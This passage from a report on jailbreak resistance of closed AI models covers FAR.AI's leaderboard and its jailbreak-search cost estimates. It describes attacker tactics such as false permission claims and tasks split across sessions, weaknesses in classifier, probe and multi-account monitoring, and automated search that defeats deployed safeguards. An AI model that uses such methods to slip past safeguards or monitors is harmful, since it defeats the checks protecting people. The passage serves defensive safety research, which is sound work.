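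On this evidence, developers have good reason to publish methods, test pipelines and defensive training data, which others can rebuild with few resources, and to withhold an attacker model that took a frontier laboratory's resources to train. Jao and Lampinen's release of their code is easier to justify, because their probes need the target's activations and so only the provider can run them on a closed model.

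## How much search closed models withstand

Developers tend to describe their safeguards in their own terms and to compare a new model only with its predecessor, so outsiders learn little about whether one company's model is harder to break than another's. In July 2026 FAR.AI published a test of four closed models under the same conditions. Its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold across the four.

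### A test with 1,500 fixed attacks

Timm and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 through their APIs. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half have an openly harmful purpose, and the rest are technical requests that state no purpose but have little or no legitimate use. Outside specialists reviewed the technical half and agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary industry. A jailbroken DeepSeek model wrote most of the requests, and open models rated the technical ones, because closed models often refused to.

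Repeating a request without a jailbreak rarely produced usable help. The researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times. Grok gave usable help at least once on 15 of them, Gemini and GPT on one each, and Claude on none.

For the jailbreaks, the researchers collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, which fit together in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Trying every combination on every request and every model would have taken more than two million attempts, so each candidate went through a funnel, separately for each model and area:

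1. The candidate faces 8 requests and advances if it works on at least 4.
2. It faces 24 new requests and advances if it works on at least 12.
3. It faces all 72 requests in the area and counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 54, which is 75%.

The first stage removes weak candidates with little effort and loses few good ones. If successes are independent, a candidate that works on 75% of requests passes 97% of the time, and one that works on 20% passes 6% of the time.

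| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-chosen candidates | Average spending per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |

A jailbreak counts here if it was universal in at least one area. FAR.AI's judge misses about a quarter of real successes, so the counts are more likely too low than too high.

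The expert's knowledge raised the share of successful candidates about 12-fold on Grok and 26-fold on Gemini. The expert's combinations did best on the same models and in the same areas as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. The expert's combinations also worked in three or more areas much more often than the random ones, and most of the successful random ones worked in only one. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any particular model.

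Newer models were not always harder to break. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also yielded no universal jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal biological jailbreaks that the expert's candidates had produced on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other area. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), a separate test by the security company F5, also ranked Claude Fable 5 highest and Grok 4.5 lowest.

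Biology was the best-defended area. Random search found no universal jailbreak there on any of the four models, and all four companies' systems blocked most plain biological requests (81% to 100%) before the model wrote anything. Outside biology, Gemini's system blocked almost no plain requests. This suggests that much of the resistance came from the filters around the models. Filters can't explain all of it, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every chemical attack even though its system blocked fewer than 3% of plain chemical requests.

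### What a find costs

The simplest estimate of the cost per jailbreak is the amount FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and found 63, or $58 each. It spent about $5,000 on Gemini and found 18, or $278 each.

Random search found no universal attack in biology, and most of the attacks it found worked in only one area. These technical results contradict the launch statement's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every area tested on Grok.

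An average over many finds also answers a slightly odd question. An attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop paying after finding it. On the other hand, a large number of finds may be variations on one idea, which makes the model look easier to break than it is. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first confirmed success. The expected cost is

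$$C = \bar c \,\times\, \left[\,8 + \bar s\,(103-8)\,\right] \,\times\, \frac{N}{\sum_v w_v} \,\times\, D$$

The first factor, $\bar c$, is the average price of one attempt. The bracket is the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets 8 attempts, and the share $\bar s$ that does well enough continues to 103 attempts in total. A sample of 103 is large enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of wrongly rejecting the stronger one.

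The third factor is the average number of candidates the attacker has to try. $N$ is the number of candidates in the pool, and $w_v$ is the estimated chance that candidate $v$ passes both the short test and the long one. The last factor, $D$, corrects for duplicates:

$$D = \frac{\sum_{u,v} w_u w_v\,\rho_{uv}}{\sum_v w_v^2}$$

Here $\rho_{uv}$ measures how much two candidates' techniques overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same set, ignoring techniques that every candidate shares. For ten equally good candidates, $D$ is 1 if no two share a technique, 5.5 if each pair overlaps by half, and 10 if all ten use the same techniques. In the shop's search for refund promises, ten successful questions that all mention a damaged parcel would count as little more than one weakness.

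Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and a tenth of candidates pass the short test. A candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average, or $1.75. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the search costs $87.50, and correcting for duplicates by a factor of 2 raises that to $175. Without the short test, every candidate would need all 103 attempts, and the same search would cost about $1,030.

By this method, breaking Grok cost between $102 and $206 in each area other than biology, and breaking Gemini cost between $307 and $581. An attacker who skipped the short test would have paid roughly five to eleven times as much. When the researchers varied the short test from 1 to 30 attempts, the median estimate ranged from $122 to $323 for Grok and from $285 to $979 for Gemini, but Grok was always cheaper to break.

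The two methods can rank areas differently. In FAR.AI's launch statement, cyberattacks are Grok's weakest area, at $24 per find, but by the second method they are the most expensive of the four areas with any finds, at $206. This may be because many of the cyber finds were near-duplicates. The "hundredfold" gap also compares an average from the first method with a bound from the second. With the second method for both, the bound for the strong models is 69 to 139 times Grok's cost, depending on the area.

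### What zero finds can show

A search that finds nothing can still put a limit on how common universal jailbreaks are in the pool. If a share $p$ of the combinations are universal, the chance that 1,000 random ones include none is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx \frac{3}{1000}$$

By the statistical rule of three, zero finds in 1,000 trials give 95% confidence that the true share is below 0.3%. But the pool contains more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The result for Claude and GPT is therefore compatible with a very large number of universal jailbreaks that the test missed.

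FAR.AI converted this limit into a dollar cost by using 3 instead of zero for the expected successes in its cost formula, which gave a bound of about $14,200. The formula calculates an average, although Timm and colleagues describe the bound as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. If the true share were 0.3%, about 63% of attackers would find a universal jailbreak before spending that average. The same figure appears for every model and area where no universal jailbreak was found, including biology on Grok and Gemini, so it can't be used to tell which of the two strong models is stronger.

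The bound also applies only to someone who picks combinations from this pool at random. FAR.AI's expert did far better than that on the two weaker models, and a search that learns from the target's replies might do better still.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All 1,500 candidates were fixed in advance. FAR.AI's funnel used a candidate's partial success only to decide whether to keep testing it, whereas a refinement loop would use that partial success to write a better candidate. The leaderboard therefore tests selection, much like best-of-n, and doesn't measure refinement loops directly.

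Timm and colleagues left out "dynamic" methods, which query the target repeatedly and change the attack in response, because running such a search for every combination and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that dynamic methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

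A model can resist fixed attacks far better than adaptive ones. Meta-SecAlign, for example, stopped nearly all fixed prompt injections but few of those found by a strong adaptive search. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Any model that does badly on it is easy to break, but a refinement loop may also break models that do well.

At least one of the two models with no finds has failed elsewhere. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

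The best figures on adaptive attacks come from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose red team attacks each model until it succeeds. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's summary of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, reports that the time the team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the red team, gave the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours for models six months apart.

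The team had still broken every system it tested. Within a single model, breaking the defences took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A model's capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack, and Davies attributes the improvement to engineering effort.

The most recent figure is similar. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That was probably GPT-5.5 or an earlier model, since GPT-5.5 was still OpenAI's latest when FAR.AI began testing a month later. If it was GPT-5.5, a few skilled people got hacking advice within a working day from a model on which 1,500 fixed attacks had produced no universal jailbreak, although getting some hacking advice is easier than finding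 a universal jailbreak.

Expert time can also be cheaper than random search. At $500 an hour, seven hours of work would cost $3,500, a quarter of FAR.AI's bound. Few people have the skill, but automation partly replaces it. The Star reports that testers at the AI Security Institute used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to an unnamed system, which eventually gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated search that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

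### Newer models

Several of the models FAR.AI tested already have successors. Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking contests, maintains the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers models up to November 2026. It gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. The table adds how many attempts would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success if attempts were independent.

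| Model | Chemical, per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Biological, per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 50 | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 30 | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 12 | 6.2% | 11 |

These percentages are not comparable with FAR.AI's, because a success here is one harmful answer, whereas FAR.AI required a jailbreak to work on three-quarters of the requests in an area. The numbers of attempts are probably also too low, because some requests are much harder than others.

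In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, the share of attempts that broke the model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Contestants see the replies and can adapt, so contests are closer to a refinement loop than FAR.AI's test is, with people proposing the attacks. The tracker lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, but all the breaks came from 1,179 of them.

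Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduces a newer index that shares the leaderboard's main limitation. Its score combines how often models refuse harmful requests with how often they answer harmless ones. This stops a model from doing well by refusing everything, which FAR.AI's count of jailbreaks would not penalise. One of the index's five parts tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques, but Artificial Analysis has left more sophisticated ones to later versions.

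### What attackers actually do

The attackers whose prompt logs have become public used far simpler methods. Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of the logs on August 4, 2026. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online. They had mostly used closed models, through coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

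Talos found no sophisticated techniques for tricking the models. Its researchers wrote that "most of the time it was a simple, 'I'm allowed to do this'", as quoted in IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*. Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* adds that attackers could convince the models just by claiming to own the target system or to be hunting for bugs on its owner's behalf. Some attackers also divided their work so that no single request looked harmful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. Talos saw the same pattern with every provider's models.

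These methods were good enough for real crimes. CyberExperts' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026) mentions an operator who used nearly 2,000 Android televisions under their control to flood other people's systems with traffic. It also describes the closest thing to automated search in the logs, an attacker's program that reworded requests before sending them. Rewording without scoring the replies is not a refinement loop. Cisco Talos reports that skilled attackers are building platforms that automate breaking into computers, rather than searching for a model's weaknesses.

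The logs come from people careless enough to expose them, so the most careful attackers are probably missing. They also come largely from coding tools, so a script that queried a model directly through its API might have left no trace. And they mainly concern hacking, where a claim of permission is plausible because professional testers often do have it. The same claim would be much less help to someone asking about nerve agents.

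Providers' own threat reports have a different gap, since they can't include a successful search, or any other misuse, that the provider didn't notice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including hacking, fraud, influence operations and biological misuse.

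People also query closed models systematically and at large scale outside jailbreak research. In February 2026, Google reported that it had disrupted attempts by companies and researchers around the world to extract Gemini's capabilities, which can involve training another model on Gemini's answers. These actors wanted to copy the model rather than get past its refusals.

A search for jailbreaks would leave less evidence than the use of the jailbreaks it finds. One person can find a universal jailbreak that many others reuse, and the logs of those other users would show only the finished text. AI Frontiers reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, but that doesn't show whether a person or a program found them.

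Public evidence of automated jailbreak search against closed models comes almost entirely from researchers and official testers, most likely because most attackers haven't needed it. Someone who can get help by claiming permission has no reason to run a search, and someone who gets a refusal from one model can try another with weaker safeguards. That would change if every provider's safeguards became as strong as the best, or if only the best-defended models could do what an attacker wanted.

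## Classifiers that judge one exchange at a time

Most safeguards on closed models work on a single exchange (one request and its reply), along with anything earlier in the same conversation. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, sorts developers' measures into three levels: changes to the model, monitoring and access control during use, and the tests that inform its release. The single-exchange safeguards, which belong to the first two levels, are refusal training and classifiers that examine the text or the model's internal workings. These classifiers are usually stateless, so they judge an attacker's thousandth attempt as they would have judged the first.

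### What each layer reads

Refusal training doesn't add to the cost of a request, but it isn't enough by itself. In a test described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with refusal training as its only safeguard, blocked only 14% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts.

An input filter reads the request before the model answers. An output filter reads the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Both are usually smaller language models, so the provider pays for a second model to process every exchange.

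A reasoning monitor reads the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which the provider can see even when customers can't. Timm and colleagues recommend such monitors because the reasoning may show that a model is about to comply before the answer appears. Hidden reasoning also doesn't have to follow customers' instructions about the style of the answer. But Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that the signal is imperfect and can get worse if developers train a model against the monitor. Models may also come to reveal less of their reasoning. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI was exploring a technique with this effect.

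An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the network while the model runs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

where $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability of harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing extra. In 2025 Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size.

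| Layer | What it reads | When it can act | Extra cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | the conversation | as the model answers | none |
| Input filter | the request | before the answer | a second model |
| Output filter | the reply | during the answer | a second model |
| Reasoning monitor | the model's written reasoning | before or during the answer | a second model, on what may be a long text |
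| Activation probe | the model's internal numbers | at every token | very little |

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025. The "constitution" is a list of rules about which kinds of content are allowed. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic had Claude write many requests and replies of both kinds, then varied them by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It trained an input filter and an output filter on these examples and a set of harmless queries. To cover a new attack, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain, so a defender, like an attacker, can change what it optimizes for.

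In the first tests, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to find one jailbreak that would make a model guarded by a prototype answer ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing power to run. An improved version let through 4.4% of the 10,000 machine-written attempts, compared with 86% for the model alone. It used 23.7% more computing power than the model alone and raised refusals of ordinary users by 0.38 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

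Anthropic then opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its safeguards held for five days. By the seventh day, four participants had passed all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 contestants who had passed at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours.

Anthropic notes that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told contestants immediately and fairly reliably whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone seeking a weapon would usually have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the contest, although in ordinary service it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those people found.

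### The successor of 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system in three steps. They first replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the request, because some replies are recognisably harmful only in that context. The classifier assesses the request first and then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it. This took 50% more compute than the separate filters, because a larger model now read the replies.

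To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper classifier in front. It screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the better one. If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange and the first passes on a share $e$ of traffic, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it, so the pair used $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times as much compute as running the second on everything. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers another check, so the provider can make that stage very sensitive without annoying users.

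The last step replaced the first classifier with a linear probe. With $c_1$ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic passed on, compute falls to about 0.055 on the same scale, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction in the paper. Together with a newer, more efficient second-stage model, these changes cut the final system's compute about 40-fold compared with the exchange classifier alone, and about 29-fold compared with the paper's version of the 2025 design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at roughly 1%.

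The probe was awkward to train because each example had one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange can begin exactly like a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. The researchers therefore weighted each position $t$ in training in proportion to $e^{z_t/\tau}$, where $z_t$ is the probe's score before $\sigma$ converts it and $\tau$ is a constant. This gave very little weight to positions that looked harmless and a lot to confident false alarms. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not block a reply.

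When the probe does pass an exchange on, it still has a say in the verdict. The final score is

$$z = 0.55\,z_{probe} + 0.45\,z_{classifier}$$

Combining the probe with the small classifier beat using either alone on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, and also beat a pair of external classifiers. The probe's and small classifier's scores were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers, so the probe could correct some mistakes that a second text classifier would have shared.

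### What the red-teaming showed

Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack each version and try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted a flaw as high-risk if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would.

| System | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Production queries refused |
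|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters, as in 2025 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find. Its rate of flaws is the lowest in the table, but the counts are small. Even if it had been no better than the 2025 design, a test of 198,000 attempts would have found at most one flaw about 12% of the time. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes partway through. The evidence for the cost saving is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the final system is more robust than the two versions before it.

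A footnote in the paper is more relevant to refinement loops than the table. No participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no universal jailbreak for the final system.

### What a refusal rate of 0.05% means

The 0.05% comes from a month of running the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow" deployment, which normally means that a system's verdicts are recorded without affecting users. A service with 100 million requests a day would refuse

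$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0005 = 50{,}000$$

of them, or one every 1.7 seconds. It would also send 5.5 million requests a day to the second stage.

Some of these 50,000 refusals are correct. The paper gives the share of all queries refused, although Anthropic's summary calls the refused queries harmless. Most of them probably are, because real attempts to get help with such weapons must be rare. If 1,000 of the 100 million requests were real attempts and the system caught 950, the other 49,050 refusals, or 98%, would be false alarms. With 10,000 real attempts and the same catch rate, 81% of the refusals would be false alarms.

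False alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly across requests. If all the refusals fell on the 1% of requests closest to chemistry and biology, researchers in those fields would have 5% of their requests refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

Anthropic's summary describes the new refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of 2025. The drop is about a third when measured against the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of requests. The two intermediate versions refused just over a hundredth of a percentage point less than the final system, or some 12,000 to 14,000 fewer requests a day at this scale, but they needed far more computing.

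### Other developers' probes and classifiers

Google DeepMind runs probes in the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them, which concerned requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes made about as few errors as a prompted Gemini classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Long inputs were the difficulty. If a probe averages its scores over a whole text, 100 harmful tokens in a document of 100,000 barely change the result. Designs that take the highest score of any token or short stretch of tokens worked better. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs with a language model, to search for better probe designs, scoring each by its error rate. This refinement loop with a defender's objective found a probe that beat the standard ones.

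Google's two-stage system differs a little from Anthropic's in that the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model judges only the cases in between. One such combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

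OpenAI also screens conversations in stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on a high-risk subject such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines only those that do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists both blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections.

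The most detailed recent figures come from Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI, who built a cyber-misuse probe for the company's Beam model. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters but carries a running memory of the conversation from token to token. They labelled each request, action or explanation separately so that the probe could learn where in a long conversation the harm occurs. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. On new data, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text.

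A threshold of 5% would be far too strict for ordinary users if their work resembled that difficult set, but it seldom does. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while the language models flagged fewer than 0.1%. The language models were also better at judging isolated security questions when false alarms had to be rare, so specialised probes don't make text classifiers redundant.

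The probe's overhead depends on whether it shares chips with the model. When it shared the four chips that ran the model, output fell by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. On its own chip, the probe slowed output by only 0.6%, the figure in the paper's abstract, but output per chip fell by about a fifth. A provider can avoid delays by running the probe alongside the model instead of holding each token until the probe has checked it, but the probe may then flag the text too late to stop it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that offers both options and lets the provider choose whether to allow or block a reply when the probe doesn't return a result in time.

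Anthropic has since added a check that runs after the reply. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, append a short instruction to each conversation, and Claude classifies whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may itself be wrong. A 1% false-positive rate would produce a million false alarms in 100 million harmless conversations, which is too many for automatic refusals, but the check can help decide which conversations to review more closely.

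### What layers do to a search

Timm and colleagues recommend combining all these layers, so that one still works when another fails, much as a plane can land with one engine out. They advise developers to

- monitor the model's reasoning and internal signals;
- filter inputs and outputs independently, taking account of the conversation so far, and not rely on text filters alone;
- train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user cannot switch off its safety rules;
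- test combinations of jailbreak techniques as well as single ones.

They credit the strongest results on their leaderboard to more than a year of work on such layers, which Anthropic began deploying in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. This is plausible, but the leaderboard results are for whole systems, so they can't show how much each layer contributed.

In a search, the value of a layer is that it makes each candidate less likely to succeed. Suppose a candidate gets past the model's own training with probability $p_0$, and $k$ further layers miss shares $m_1, \dots, m_k$ of the candidates that reach them. The chance of success is

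$$p = p_0\,m_1 m_2 \cdots m_k$$

and the average number of independent attempts needed is $1/p$. Three layers that each miss a tenth multiply that number by 1,000 if their mistakes are independent. If all three miss the same tenth, they multiply it only by 10. This is why a probe that makes different mistakes from the text classifier is worth more than a second text classifier of similar quality.

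Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks from an automated, adaptive red-teaming agent that had broken into Beam without its probe. With the probe added, the share of attempts that succeeded unnoticed fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, which would raise the average number of attempts needed for one undetected success from 12 to about 180. The protection was uneven across the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested. Before monitoring, 77 had at least one successful attack, and 16 still had one afterwards. An attacker might therefore need far fewer attempts than the average for one of those 16, and many more for the others. The agent had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay doesn't show what would happen if a loop revised its candidates until one got past it.

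In 2026 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute showed that automated black-box search can defeat even strong deployed classifiers. Hours of human red-teaming are therefore a poor guide to how long a classifier will withstand automated attacks. The 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system took people 1,736 hours, but a program that sends one request a second could make as many in 55 hours. Most of its attempts would be worse than an expert's, and the attacker would have to pay for them and avoid being banned.

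A better classifier makes such a search take more attempts but cannot end it. It returns the same verdicts whether one account sends 50,000 forbidden requests or 50,000 accounts send one each. The provider has to link requests over time to tell these two cases apart.

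## Monitoring that links many requests

A search for a jailbreak produces many similar requests, because the loop builds each candidate from earlier ones. Suppose someone wants the shop's chatbot to promise a refund and has a program send it 200 rewrites of a complaint about a damaged parcel. A filter that reads each message separately has little reason to block it, because a real customer might have written it. The messages look suspicious when read together, because a real customer wouldn't send 200 versions of one complaint.

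Weak evidence also adds up over many requests. Suppose 100 out of a million accounts are running a search, and 20% of their requests look slightly suspicious, compared with 2% for ordinary accounts. If the provider judges each account by a single request, it flags about 20 of the accounts running searches and about 20,000 ordinary accounts. If it waits for 50 requests from each account and flags those with at least eight suspicious ones, it flags about 81 of the accounts running searches and six or seven ordinary accounts.

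This assumes that an honest user's suspicious requests are independent accidents, but they often aren't. Most of a toxicologist's questions may look suspicious, and a rule that counts suspicious requests will flag the toxicologist as reliably as the searcher.

### Decisions with and without memory

Let $x_t$ be the exchange that reaches the provider at step $t$, including anything earlier in the same conversation. A stateless classifier bases its decision $D_t$ on that exchange alone. Stateful monitoring also uses a record $h_t$ of earlier exchanges and updates it each time:

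$$\text{stateless: } D_t = g(x_t) \qquad\qquad \text{stateful: } D_t = g(x_t, h_t), \quad h_{t+1} = u(h_t, x_t)$$

Here $g$ is the decision rule and $u$ is the rule for updating the record, which may cover one account or all of them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists the usual parts of such a defence for image classifiers. A feature extractor $H$ turns each query into something a program can compare, and a store $Q$ holds the earlier queries. The defence rejects a query or bans the account if the closest match in the store exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

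$$\max_{x \in Q}\ \text{sim}\big(H(x_t), H(x)\big) > \tau$$

The idea comes from research on attacks that change a picture slightly until a classifier mislabels it. An attacker with black-box access has to submit thousands of nearly identical pictures to find the right change. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to convert each picture into 256 numbers, so that altered versions of one picture got similar numbers. Their detector compared each new query with earlier queries from the same account, and flagged the account if the average distance to the 50 most similar ones was too small.

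Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but they triggered 6,377 and 288 detections on average. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for a rule that needs 50 earlier queries. If the provider closes the account at each detection, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to get one picture mislabelled. Attacks that the researchers adapted to the detector succeeded less often and still triggered at least 82 detections on average.

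Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. At that rate, if errors are independent, an honest user who sends 700 unrelated pictures has about an even chance of a false alarm. They acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate. *Blacklight* (2020) raised other objections, including the amount of computation the similarity search needs and the detector's weakness against someone with several accounts.

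### From pictures to meaning

Text is harder to compare than pictures because requests with the same meaning may share almost no words, and changing a few words can reverse a request's meaning. Monitors for language models therefore compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Honest users also send similar requests. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that even an image detector may mistake a series of stills from a security camera for an attack. With language models, repetition is normal. A shop's software sends the same instructions with every customer's message, and anyone who optimises a prompt sends thousands of nearly identical requests. A monitor that looked only for similarity would mostly flag honest users like these. Monitors therefore also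 need some measure of how suspicious the requests are.

### A record for each user

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tests monitoring against attackers who split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions. The harmful prompts come from 50 biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse, and the harmless ones from questions on similar subjects that the same models answer. The paper measures detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing).

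Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier that checked one prompt at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76, but split tasks remained much harder to recognise.

For the stateful version, the researchers sampled between 10 and 400 prompts from each user's history and kept the 30 that looked most suspicious. A model then used those 30 together to classify the user as harmful or harmless. Keeping only the latest prompts would have lost the evidence whenever harmful prompts were rare. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the classifier, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the much smaller Llama Guard, so most of the benefit depends on a model that can relate the prompts to one another.

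Despite the monitor's AUC of 0.86, 81% to 87% of its flags were wrong when it was set to catch 90% of harmful cases. The paper calls these figures false-positive rates, but a false-positive rate would be the share of harmless users who were flagged. The study assumed that the provider could trace all of an attacker's requests to one user, and it did not measure how quickly the monitor worked.

### Clusters across accounts

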